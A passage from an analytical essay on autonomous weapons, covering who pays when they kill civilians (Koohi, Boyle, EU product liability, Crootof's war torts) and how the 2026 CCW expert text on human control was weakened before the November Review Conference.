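Judge Stephen Reinhardt, who wrote the opinion, thought judges were competent to decide the case. American courts had reviewed military decisions before, he noted, even for enemy civilians, and awarding damages would not require them to direct operations. But he found that the government was immune. It has consented by statute to many negligence suits, but not to claims arising from "combatant activities" in time of war, and Reinhardt held that this exception covered the undeclared fighting in the Persian Gulf. He added that the result would have been the same if the crew had deliberately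 shot down a civilian aircraft to further military aims.

An autonomous strike would almost certainly fall under the same exception, which depends on the kind of activity, not on how carefully anyone carried it out. It would make no difference whether an officer had studied the bus for an hour or nobody had looked at it.

The manufacturers had no immunity of their own, but Reinhardt held that the exception protected them too. In his view, it reflects the principle that in combat "no duty of reasonable care is owed" to the people against whom forces direct an authorised attack. He relied partly on the airliner's failure to make its civilian status known to the ship's crew, although the navy's investigation had found that the airliner was sending a civilian code.

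### Suing the manufacturer

American manufacturers have a second defence, which comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, survived a crash off Virginia in 1983 but drowned because he could not get out. His father argued that the escape hatch was badly designed, since it opened outwards against the water, and a jury awarded him $725,000. The Supreme Court held that a contractor is not liable for a design defect in military equipment if three conditions hold:

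- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment conformed to them.
- The supplier warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The court reasoned that contractors facing such lawsuits would either refuse to build what the government wanted or charge more for it.

This defence may fit learned software badly. The court gave the example of a government that orders an air conditioner with a set cooling power but does not specify its construction. A rule requiring a safety feature would not conflict with that contract, so the maker could still be liable for leaving the feature out. An army that orders software able to recognise 95% of enemy vehicles has likewise specified a result, and has not approved a network that mistakes luggage for a gun mount. The third condition also helps victims, because a company that hides a known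 fault loses its protection. But in a combat case the manufacturer can still rely on *Koohi*. *Tort Suits Against Federal Contractors* describes significant disagreement among American courts about how widely the combat exception protects contractors, so some claims might survive.

European law looks more generous to victims, at least as written. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products without proof of fault, and it covers software and AI. It excludes nuclear accidents covered by treaty and open-source software developed outside commercial activity, but not weapons. Manufacturers can also remain responsible after a sale if they can still supply software updates. The directive applies from 9 December 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU product liability for AI and software* (2025), which also discusses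 the withdrawal of a separate proposal on liability for AI. The EU's AI Act does not help victims of autonomous weapons, because it excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

A claim over the bus would still be difficult. The widow would have to show that the munition was less safe than people are entitled to expect, a test that is hard to apply to a product made to kill. She could argue that a munition sold to hit armoured vehicles is defective if it hits buses. The manufacturer might answer that the army used it on the wrong road. A European court might also apply the law of the country where the strike took place, in which case the directive would not help her.

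### Crootof's war torts

Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, distinguishes crimes from torts, which are civil wrongs that oblige someone to compensate a victim. Domestic courts developed modern tort law during the Industrial Revolution, when machines were injuring people unintentionally. Crootof thinks autonomous weapons create the same need for tort law in war. In her 2016 article she defines "war torts" as serious violations of the laws of war for which a state must answer, and argues that states should be strictly liable for what their autonomous weapons do. A victim would not have to prove that anyone acted intentionally, recklessly or even carelessly.

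She favors strict liability mainly because victims could almost never show which programmer, manufacturer or officer had been careless, and because it affects how often a state uses a dangerous weapon. If states paid only for carelessness, a careful army would owe nothing however many strikes it ordered. Under strict liability it would pay for every wrong strike, so it would have a reason to order fewer strikes, use the weapons where there are fewer people and protect them against hacking.

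Crootof's 2016 proposal has a gap in the case where the families most need it. If war torts are violations of the laws of war, and an unforeseeable fault involves no violation, then strict liability does not apply. Crootof (2022), also called *War Torts*, avoids this problem by proposing that states pay for civilian harm from any weapon, whether the act was lawful or unlawful. The table applies both versions to the bus, with the known-risk strike on the mostly civilian road.

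| Version of the strike | Existing state responsibility | American courts | War torts, 2016 | War torts, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | State must pay | Barred if meant to further military aims | State must pay | State must pay |
| Known risk | State must pay | Barred | State must pay | State must pay |
| Unforeseen fault | Probably nothing owed | Barred | Unclear | State must pay |

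In the 2016 article, Crootof suggests a treaty with its own tribunal, and independent "International Representative Plaintiffs" who could sue on behalf of victims whose governments will not. In *Implementing War Torts*, Crootof (2023) also considers claims commissions, victims' funds and domestic courts. States already set up special bodies for particular wars, such as the claims commission for Ukraine, but these help only the victims of conflicts for which there is enough political support to create one.

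### Cost, consent and the price of a life

The cost of compensation would depend heavily on where an army used its weapons. Suppose each strike on a civilian vehicle kills three people, and the state pays the Iran Air average of about $213,000 for each death. On the road where half the traffic is military, about one strike in 100 hits a civilian vehicle, so compensation adds roughly $6,400 per strike. On the road with 20 military vehicles among 1,000, ten of every 29 strikes hit civilian vehicles, and compensation adds about $220,000 per strike. The second figure is large enough for a treasury to notice, which is the effect Crootof wants.

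Reinhardt's reasons for keeping tort law out of combat are also objections to war torts. He feared that liability would make soldiers too cautious in battle. This objection is weaker when the state pays, because most of the decisions that strict liability would influence are made before the fighting, such as which munition to buy and where to allow it. His other objection is harder to answer. He saw little sense in compensating only the few victims harmed by negligence when war harms countless innocent people. Similarly, it seems unfair to compensate a family if an autonomous munition hit their bus but not if a shell did. Doing so might even persuade an army to use artillery that kills more civilians. Crootof's wider version of war torts removes this unfairness but would cost much more.

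That makes state consent the most serious obstacle. Governments have negotiated more than a dozen treaties on liability for environmental damage across borders, but few have entered into force. Crootof hopes that states would accept war torts because they could pay without admitting a crime. The United States did offer money to the Iran Air families soon after the attack, while rejecting the accusation of a massacre. But governments may like voluntary payments because they keep control of them. States that will not accept binding rules on autonomous weapons are unlikely to accept a tribunal that can order them to pay compensation. A willing state could begin alone by letting foreign victims of its autonomous weapons sue in its courts.

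Another objection is moral: a rich army may come to see civilian deaths as an expense it can afford if compensation adds only about $6,400 to the average cost of a strike, as on the half-military road. Payments based on lost earnings would also make it cheapest to endanger the poor, though a flat sum for each death would avoid this. Crootof intends war torts to work alongside criminal law, and a state that paid for an indiscriminate attack would still have broken the law. But states may pay instead of investigating, so a compensation scheme should also require them to publish what went wrong.

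### Whether human control helps the victims

Under strict liability, a state compensates victims whether or not a human controlled the weapon. The widow of a man killed in a strike on a bus would receive the same sum whether an officer approved the strike or nobody saw the bus. Human control could still reduce the number of claims if it prevented strikes on the wrong targets, and the cost of compensation would give armies a reason to find out which checks prevent them.

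Under existing law, control can affect whether there was a breach. A victim has a claim if an army skipped a feasible check, as in the second version of Pacholska's case, but may be owed nothing if the army performed the check and was still honestly mistaken. Under the draft treaty text that Nayak and colleagues wrote for autonomous cyber weapons, a state would escape responsibility if it showed that its control over the weapon had met a set standard and that the harm came from an action outside the weapon's programmed limits. If the same rule applied to munitions, a family would receive no compensation when a well-supervised munition strayed out of its search area and killed a relative.

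A rule on human control could help victims mainly through the records it requires. Even when claimants don't have to prove fault, they must prove which side's munition caused the harm. Where both armies fly similar drones, a victim's family may have only fragments of one as evidence. Launch logs that name the officer, the area and the time could settle the question, provided that an independent body can make the army hand them over.

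## How the four concerns combine in a rule on human control

An officer can control an autonomous weapon by scouting the road before launch, watching a video feed, keeping a radio link open or signing to accept responsibility for the result. Each measure helps with some of the four concerns and does little for the others. One way to separate the concerns is to suppose that one of them has disappeared and ask which objections to the weapon remain.

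### Removing the concerns one at a time

Suppose the munition over the road struck only what its user meant it to strike. Nobody would die because software had mistaken a bus for a troop carrier. Civilians could still die near a correctly chosen target, as they did in the strike on the Hamas commander Ibrahim Biari, and a commander could still choose to attack buses. The argument from dignity would be just as strong, because it doesn't depend on mistakes. Someone would still have to make the legal judgement of whether destroying the tank beside the farmhouse justified the danger to the people inside, and a gun that recognised people perfectly would still kill unlawfully at a peacetime border. But prosecutors' task would be easier, because a flawless munition could hit a bus only if a person had chosen the bus as the target.

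If instead a fund fully compensated every injured civilian and bereaved family, regardless of fault, it would remove only part of the concern about legal liability. The widow from the bus would not need to sue anyone, but a commander who targeted buses would still deserve a trial. Launching over a mostly civilian road would be no more lawful. The fund would do nothing for enemy soldiers killed without a human decision, since the laws of war generally permit killing them. It would reduce civilian deaths only if the cost made armies more careful.

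The case for human control is much weaker if the weapon strikes only uncrewed warships. Nobody dies, so the argument from dignity does not apply. A state would still be responsible for sinking a neutral country's vessel, and a government might not want a machine to start a war by sinking an enemy's. But a weapon that searches only for uncrewed warships may also strike other vessels. In a busy strait where only two of every 1,000 vessels are uncrewed warships, a weapon with the error rates from the road example would again aim about 84% of its strikes at the wrong targets, many of them with people aboard. The navy would also have to choose waters with hardly any other traffic.

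The debate would continue even if autonomous weapons complied perfectly with the laws of war. Those laws accept some civilian deaths near military targets, so such deaths would still occur. Courts would have no war crimes to try, but the victims' families would probably receive no compensation under existing law.

Better technology affects the concern about dignity less than the other three. Liability, unlike the others, arises only after someone has been harmed. This is a reason to prioritize clauses that prevent wrong strikes, although the prospect of a trial can also prevent some.

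### What each concern requires of a person

The table divides human control into five parts.

| | Civilian harm | Dignity and human rights | Laws of war | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | The weapon's error rate in this traffic, and who is in the area | Whose lives are at stake | Whether each foreseeable strike would be lawful | The weapon's known faults, and a record of what the user knew |
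| Time | Enough to catch mistakes | Enough to reason about a killing | Enough to judge the attack before launch and keep checking where feasible | Enough to make a failure to act the person's fault |
| Power to stop | Useful if people mostly stop the wrong strikes | A real chance to refuse | Necessary where feasible | A clear duty to use it |
| Moral judgement | None, if the machine makes fewer mistakes | Essential | Needed to weigh civilian harm against military advantage | Not needed beyond the awareness that makes someone guilty |
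| Answerability | Helps if it makes people careful | A person must be the author of the killing | Commanders answer for the attack | A named person who had the authority to refuse |

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the Group of Governmental Experts, asked states whether a person must always exercise control while the weapon selects and strikes its target, or could sometimes do so beforehand. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* lists the question among his guiding questions for a consultation. The table suggests that the answer depends on the concern. If scouts have found the road empty and the mission lasts 15 minutes, a decision at launch may be enough to protect civilians and comply with the law. That decision also gives prosecutors a clear act to examine. On dignity, Heyns might accept control through programming if a human could override the machine,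 while Shany and Shereshevsky want someone to be able to refuse the particular strike.

According to a United Nations transcript, one delegation defended the term "human control" as necessary for determining who is legally responsible for a violation. This is partly right, because control helps show who could have prevented the harm. But an army can record who launched a munition without giving that person much control over it. A court might then identify the officer from the launch log but find that the officer did nothing wrong.

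### Where the requirements conflict

A human veto can make it easier to assign legal liability while leaving a town more exposed to attack. Suppose 30 drones come within range of the town's defences over three minutes, and the defence system could shoot them all down by itself. If an operator must approve each shot and needs ten seconds to check the target, the system can fire at only 18, and 12 drones get through. If each kills one civilian on average, the veto results in 12 deaths that the system would have prevented by itself.

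The veto could also save lives, because an automatic system might shoot down an airliner. If the airliner carries 150 people and the chance of shooting it down during the attack is one in 500, the expected loss is 0.3 deaths. If the chance is one in ten, the expected loss is 15 deaths, and the veto becomes the safer choice, provided that the operator catches the mistake. The crew of USS Vincennes failed to recognize the airliner it shot down.

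Enough staff would resolve some of this conflict, since two operators could approve all 30 shots. But if the drones arrived within 30 seconds, the town would need ten operators, so it would make more sense to move the human decision earlier. The officer in charge could close the airspace to airliners, restrict the system to objects that look and fly like drones, and sign an order to switch it to automatic. The drones have nobody aboard, so human dignity doesn't require approval for each shot, and a court could judge the officer's decision to sign the order.

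The United States relies on cases like this one. In the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani explain the US view that a rigid requirement could keep operators constantly in manual mode and slow their response to fast threats. They suggest that a defensive counter-drone system may need less human input during an attack than a loitering munition in a city. This comparison is a strong argument against requiring approval for every shot by every weapon, but it also supports stricter rules for the munition in the city.

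The power to stop a strike has another drawback, because it usually depends on a radio link that an enemy can use to locate the operator. Without the link, an army has to rely on much tighter limits on where and for how long the weapon can operate.

Greater accuracy can also make a weapon harder to understand. Any officer can understand a target profile based on hull length and engine heat, but that profile also fits buses. A neural network might distinguish buses from troop carriers much better, although nobody could fully explain how. Australia told the expert group that a system should be "sufficiently or adequately predictable and explainable to inform the human judgment", according to a United Nations transcript. This standard is sensible because how predictable and explainable the system must be depends on what the officer has to decide.

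### From the December draft to the September text

The expert group adopted its report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its core is a set of elements for a possible instrument, developed from a draft that the chair had been revising since 2024. Comparing these elements with the December 2025 draft shows what the group gave up to reach agreement.

| Clause in the December 2025 draft | Main concerns | By September 2026 |
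|---|---|---|
| No use if people cannot anticipate and limit the weapon's effects as the law requires | Civilian harm, laws of war | Still there |
| No making or transferring weapons that nobody can use lawfully | Civilian harm through spread | Gone |
| Human judgement and control | All four, but mainly the laws of war | Still a requirement, in different words |
| Use only against "military objects" within a set perimeter | Civilian harm | Limit on targets gone |
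| Users and commanders understand what the weapon can and cannot do | Civilian harm, liability | Weaker |
| Responsibility stays with people, not machines | Liability | Still there |

The chair removed the clause on making and transferring weapons on 3 September, the day before the group finished. He explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken existing obligations. The United Nations transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), shows that Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion and Armenia asked for language on transfers and diversion. United Nations records of the next meeting show that Chile, Cuba, New Zealand and the Philippines also objected or expressed regret. The deletion matters because recognition software is easy to copy, and an army that follows every rule on use could still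 sell a munition to a militia that ignores them.

Deleting the old paragraph 34 also changed the numbering. Human Rights Watch and the ICRC had asked states to protect paragraph 36 of the July draft, on human control, which then became paragraph 35.

A small change of wording weakened the requirement for information. The December draft required states to ensure that commanders and operators understood a weapon's capabilities and limitations. In September the chair said that understanding was difficult to ensure, so states would instead have to ensure that these "can be understood". An army could meet the new requirement by writing a clear manual, even if the officer who launched the munition had never read it. Chile also complained that explainability no longer had the same standing as predictability, reliability and traceability.

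The wording on control also changed. The December draft required "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Presenting the adopted report the following week, in den Bosch spoke of "control and human judgment", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Read literally, this phrase leaves open whether a human must exercise the control. The United States may have found it easier to accept, since its delegation had refused the term "human control" in March and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". Good faith would be a poor substitute for control, because the officers who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each name from Lavender may have acted in good faith.

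The chair also described the purpose of this control as compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict". The December draft had referred more broadly to international law, so the newer phrase offers even less protection to someone who approaches the automatic gun at a border in peacetime.

Even the December draft was weak on some points. It called for a way to deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" a mechanism such as self-destruction, so a munition set to self-destruct after two hours would comply even if nobody could stop it before then. On dignity, it included a version of the Martens Clause and "due regard for ethical considerations", but it did not require anyone to decide that a particular person should die. It included a provision for states to investigate possible violations but none for compensating victims. In an op-ed summarised in the Asser Institute's *AI Is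 killing autonomously* (2026), León Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that the adopted elements still leave a gap in enforcement when human control is absent. He is right that requiring control is not enough, because a law also has to specify what happens when someone ignores the requirement.

Human Rights Watch (2026) warned at the start of the final session that anything weaker than the July draft would undo years of progress. Afterwards, its *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) acknowledged that the result did not fully reflect that progress but described it as a sufficient basis for negotiations. That assessment seems fair. The text's main prohibitions mostly restate existing law, but its requirements on human control, testing and automation bias give negotiators something to make stricter.

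### Which weapons the adopted text covers

The description of autonomous weapons in paragraph 25 is based on what a system can do. According to a UN transcript, the chair said for the record that the group had considered but not adopted proposals to base it on a system's purpose or primary function. A manufacturer therefore could not avoid the rules by advertising an autonomous munition as one that usually waits for approval.

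The chair also explained that a weapon falls outside the description if a human chooses a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation, but not if the human chooses a category, such as armoured vehicles. The Pentagon's directive makes a similar distinction.

This is reasonable for a column of tanks in the desert, because someone has judged that target. It is less reassuring if the munition takes 40 minutes to reach the column and refugees have joined it by then. The group could also be large or vague. An officer might claim to have chosen "the fighters in the eastern district" as a specific group, and so avoid the rules on a weapon that actually decides who is a fighter. Negotiators could prevent this by requiring the officer to identify the members of the group, not just describe them.

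### The ICRC's two additions and the example of landmines

In its August 2026 paper, the ICRC asked for two clauses to be added to the draft, but the September text includes neither. One would ban autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or with a target profile that otherwise represents people. The other would limit other autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature.

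The wording of the first clause closely follows the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which defines such a mine as one set off by "the presence, proximity or contact of a person". States banned these mines outright in that treaty but only restricted anti-vehicle mines in a CCW protocol. The ICRC similarly proposes banning autonomous weapons aimed at people and limiting those aimed at objects.

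A soldier who lays a mine does not know who will step on it, just as the officer who switches on the gun in front of the trench does not know who will walk towards it. Neither a pressure plate nor a heat sensor can detect whether that person is a soldier, a farmer or someone trying to surrender. The ICRC also cites "experience with other weapons" when it argues that states and armed groups may acquire, modify or misuse autonomous weapons aimed at people. Mines are an obvious example, because armed groups learned to make their own from cheap parts and could build autonomous weapons from hobbyist computers and drones in much the same way.

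Autonomous munitions also differ from mines in important ways. A mine can kill a child decades after a war, while a munition with a working self-destruct timer is dangerous for only hours. A munition can also search a whole town instead of staying in one place, and engineers can improve its sensor much more than a mine's pressure plate. By 1997 mines had injured and killed civilians in many countries, whereas the evidence about autonomous weapons still consists of a few incidents. The analogy is therefore good evidence that weapons triggered by people are a workable legal category for a ban, but weaker evidence that autonomous weapons will do comparable harm.

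The ban on anti-personnel mines also shows how fragile a ban can be. The United States, Russia and China never joined the 1997 treaty, and five European states that border Russia have recently left it because they feared an invasion. A government that fears invasion might abandon a ban on autonomous weapons too.

According to the Asser Institute, a swarm of ten autonomous drones killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine two years ago. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said of the chosen area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". The ICRC's ban would probably prohibit that attack if the drones recognised people, even if no civilian was nearby. The test in the September text is whether people could anticipate and limit the effects. They arguably could if everyone in the area could lawfully be attacked, but a wounded or surrendering soldier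 there would not be a lawful target.

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that the rule of distinction limits when and where armies may use autonomous weapons but cannot justify a blanket ban of this kind on existing or near-future ones. This is convincing on distinction, because a gun that covers a sealed trench line may never encounter a civilian. But the ICRC also points to surrendering and wounded soldiers, the spread of the weapons, and their possible use by police. The dignity argument gives another reason for a ban.

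The ICRC would prohibit autonomous weapons from selecting people as targets but still allow them to select crewed tanks. The laws of war explain this distinction better than dignity does, because people gain and lose legal protection from attack much faster than tanks do. Dignity cannot explain it, since an attack on a crewed tank can also kill the people inside.

The second clause would protect a bus that had carried soldiers earlier in the day. The ICRC cites the December draft as an earlier version of this limit, but that draft said only "military objects", which might include a bus while soldiers were using it. The new limit would sometimes prevent an autonomous weapon from selecting a lawful target, such as a villa that the enemy uses as a command post. The army could still attack the villa after a person had selected it, so this restriction seems acceptable.

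Like the ban on targeting people, this clause limits what users may aim at but not how often the weapon hits the wrong target, and a rule needs to limit both.

On 3 December, the ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on its law blog, renewed the call for a ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people.

### What the main states want

The American delegation makes three arguments in nearly every session, according to the Lieber Institute: existing law already requires human judgment where it matters, fixed standards would handicap armies against enemies who ignore them, and people remain accountable throughout a weapon's life. The United States also fears that too much emphasis on controlling machines could distract from commanders' accountability. The second argument would also count against the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks, since an enemy who ignores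 that ban gains an advantage too. The third is true, but the officer still needs to know how long the munition may search. Mako and Al-Thani think the flexible American standard could become a formality without further safeguards, such as minimum review procedures and stricter control for riskier functions.

Russia told a preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing argument for new preventive restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. It called human control important but wanted each state to decide what form that control takes. States would then have to do almost nothing to meet the requirement, the same problem that led Article 36 to add the word "meaningful".

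Turkey joined the consensus on condition that the text created no new obligations. It said even clauses that use "must" bind each state only as far as its existing obligations do. This matters for Turkey because it has not joined the first Additional Protocol, the source of the treaty duty to review new weapons. Turkey also rejected any reading that would restrict legitimate research and industry or require companies to share source code or training data. A state can publish a weapon's test conditions and still protect commercial secrets, so concern about those secrets is not a good reason to oppose all transparency.

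China has given fewer public reasons. In September it said that it had made concessions and that the draft did not yet meet some of its concerns. It later welcomed the report and supported developing rules within the CCW by consensus. A 2022 Chinese working paper had proposed banning only weapons that combined several features, including that nobody could stop them and that they could learn beyond human expectations. The munition over the road does not learn, so such a ban would probably not cover it.

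Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Austria argued that different national interpretations could undermine the law, and that another round of discussion would not settle disputes the last one left open. It also complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. Its first argument is the strongest reason for a treaty, because if every state sets its own limits, each has an incentive to copy the loosest.

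Supporters of negotiations were in the majority. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 76 states willing to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, including 70 of the CCW's 128 members, but they had endorsed versions from before the September cuts. Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) reported that a committee of the UN General Assembly called for negotiations on 29 October by 163 votes to five, with nine abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against.

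### The November 2026 Review Conference

CCW members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November to decide what to do with the experts' text. The seven states had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador in charge of the relevant committee, offered a slower plan, with 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028, also leading to a draft protocol. The ICRC wanted a mandate to negotiate binding rules in 2027.

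None of them got a commitment to a treaty. JURIST reports that American and Russian opposition prevented consensus on one, and that the members instead gave the expert group two more years to draft an instrument. The group will recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, and the members will decide after the drafting ends. Switzerland, which presided, called the extended mandate "a significant step forward". The ICRC said it regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules and repeated its call for "meaningful human control". Stop Killer Robots said the mandate was diluted and would delay a ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people.

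The new mandate improves on more discussion because the group now has to write an instrument. But the same consensus rule will apply when the drafting ends, so the United States or Russia could reject a binding form, as they did in November. Meanwhile, drafters will be tempted to weaken each clause to satisfy those states, though even a weak text may not persuade them to agree to a treaty.

Supporters of the mine ban faced a similar choice in 1996, when a CCW conference agreed only to restrict anti-personnel mines. Canada then invited willing states to negotiate outside the CCW, and they signed a complete ban the following year. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could do the same, or use the General Assembly, where a majority can decide. They could include the ICRC's two clauses and a ban on transfers without needing the agreement of the United States or Russia. The treaty would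 not bind either country unless it joined, but it could restrict what its members buy, sell and allow on their territory.
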